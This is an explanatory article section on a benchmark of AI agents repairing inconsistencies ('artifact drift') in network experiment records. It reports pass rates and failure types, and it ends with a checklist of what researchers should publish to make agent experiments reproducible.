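### When the record no longer matches the evidence

Researchers increasingly let agents edit configurations, logs and reports, which can introduce errors into the record of an experiment. In *Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it "artifact drift" when a record's claims no longer match its evidence. In one example, an experiment installs several forwarding rules and later removes some, but the report still lists the removed rules in the final state.

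Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, published in September, has 52 records with deliberate inconsistencies. An agent must find each inconsistency, correct it everywhere, keep the claims that are still valid and cite the evidence. The researchers tested 23 combinations of model, settings and agent software five times on each record. The agents passed in 65.3 per cent of the 5,980 runs.

| What the repair requires | Codex | Cursor | OpenCode |
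|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one visible contradiction | 98.9% | 93.8% | 60.8% |
| Correcting several visible contradictions | 97.8% | 86.5% | 49.3% |
| Following a stated relation within the record | 78.0% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Making one correction across several files | 49.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Inferring a relation that the record doesn't state | 26.3% | 28.4% | 17.0% |

The columns don't compare the three programs fairly, because OpenCode ran different models, including two very small ones. The decline down each column is more informative. An agent can correct a number in a table but overlook a conclusion in another file that depends on that number.

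The pass mark is strict, so a failure doesn't always mean that the false claim remained. Only 3.9 per cent of the failed outputs kept the original unsupported conclusion, while 22.6 per cent had an invalid format. But 33.6 per cent failed a check on preserving valid content. This is more worrying because a record can look tidy even after an agent has deleted true statements from it. Experimenters can limit this damage by making the raw logs read-only and regenerating every table from them with a script.

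The agents' repairs were also unreliable from run to run. For 27.7 per cent of configuration-record pairs, some of the five runs passed and others failed. One small model passed 59.6 per cent of records on its first run but averaged 45.4 per cent over all five, so reporting only the first run would have overstated its success rate by about 14 percentage points.

Because Zhang and colleagues planted the inconsistencies, their results don't show how common drift is in real research. But drift does occur in published papers. The FaulT-Bench paper refers to 200 scenarios almost everywhere but to 170 tickets in one sentence, which is probably left over from an earlier version. NetArena's two different averages for correctness may have a similar cause.

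### What to publish

Thareja and colleagues advise researchers to deposit all data and code, automate the whole process, fix the version of every piece of software and include a small example with its expected output. The task format proposed to the IETF can describe the problem that an agent received, but a reader also needs to know how each run took place. For an experiment with a network agent, a complete package would contain:

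- Topology: the files that build the network, with link speeds, delays, queue sizes, starting configurations and traffic.
- Images: the exact router and operating-system software, the emulator version, the host's processor and memory, and the number of networks that ran at once.
- Model version: the dated name, the provider and the dates of the runs. For a local model, add the numerical precision, serving software, graphics card, and batch and cache settings.
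- Prompts: the full text of every instruction, including tool descriptions and automatic error messages.
- Tools: their code and permissions, the limits on time and turns, the validator's rules and the scoring program.
- Seeds: those for the tasks, faults, traffic and model sampling, together with the order in which the tasks ran.
- Trajectories: every observation, stated reason and action, with times, and a separate log of the commands that the devices actually executed.
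- Failures: the result of every run, including crashes, refused actions and runs without an answer, with the rule for excluding any of them.
- Interventions: each occasion on which a person approved, corrected, restarted or helped the agent, and what the person did.
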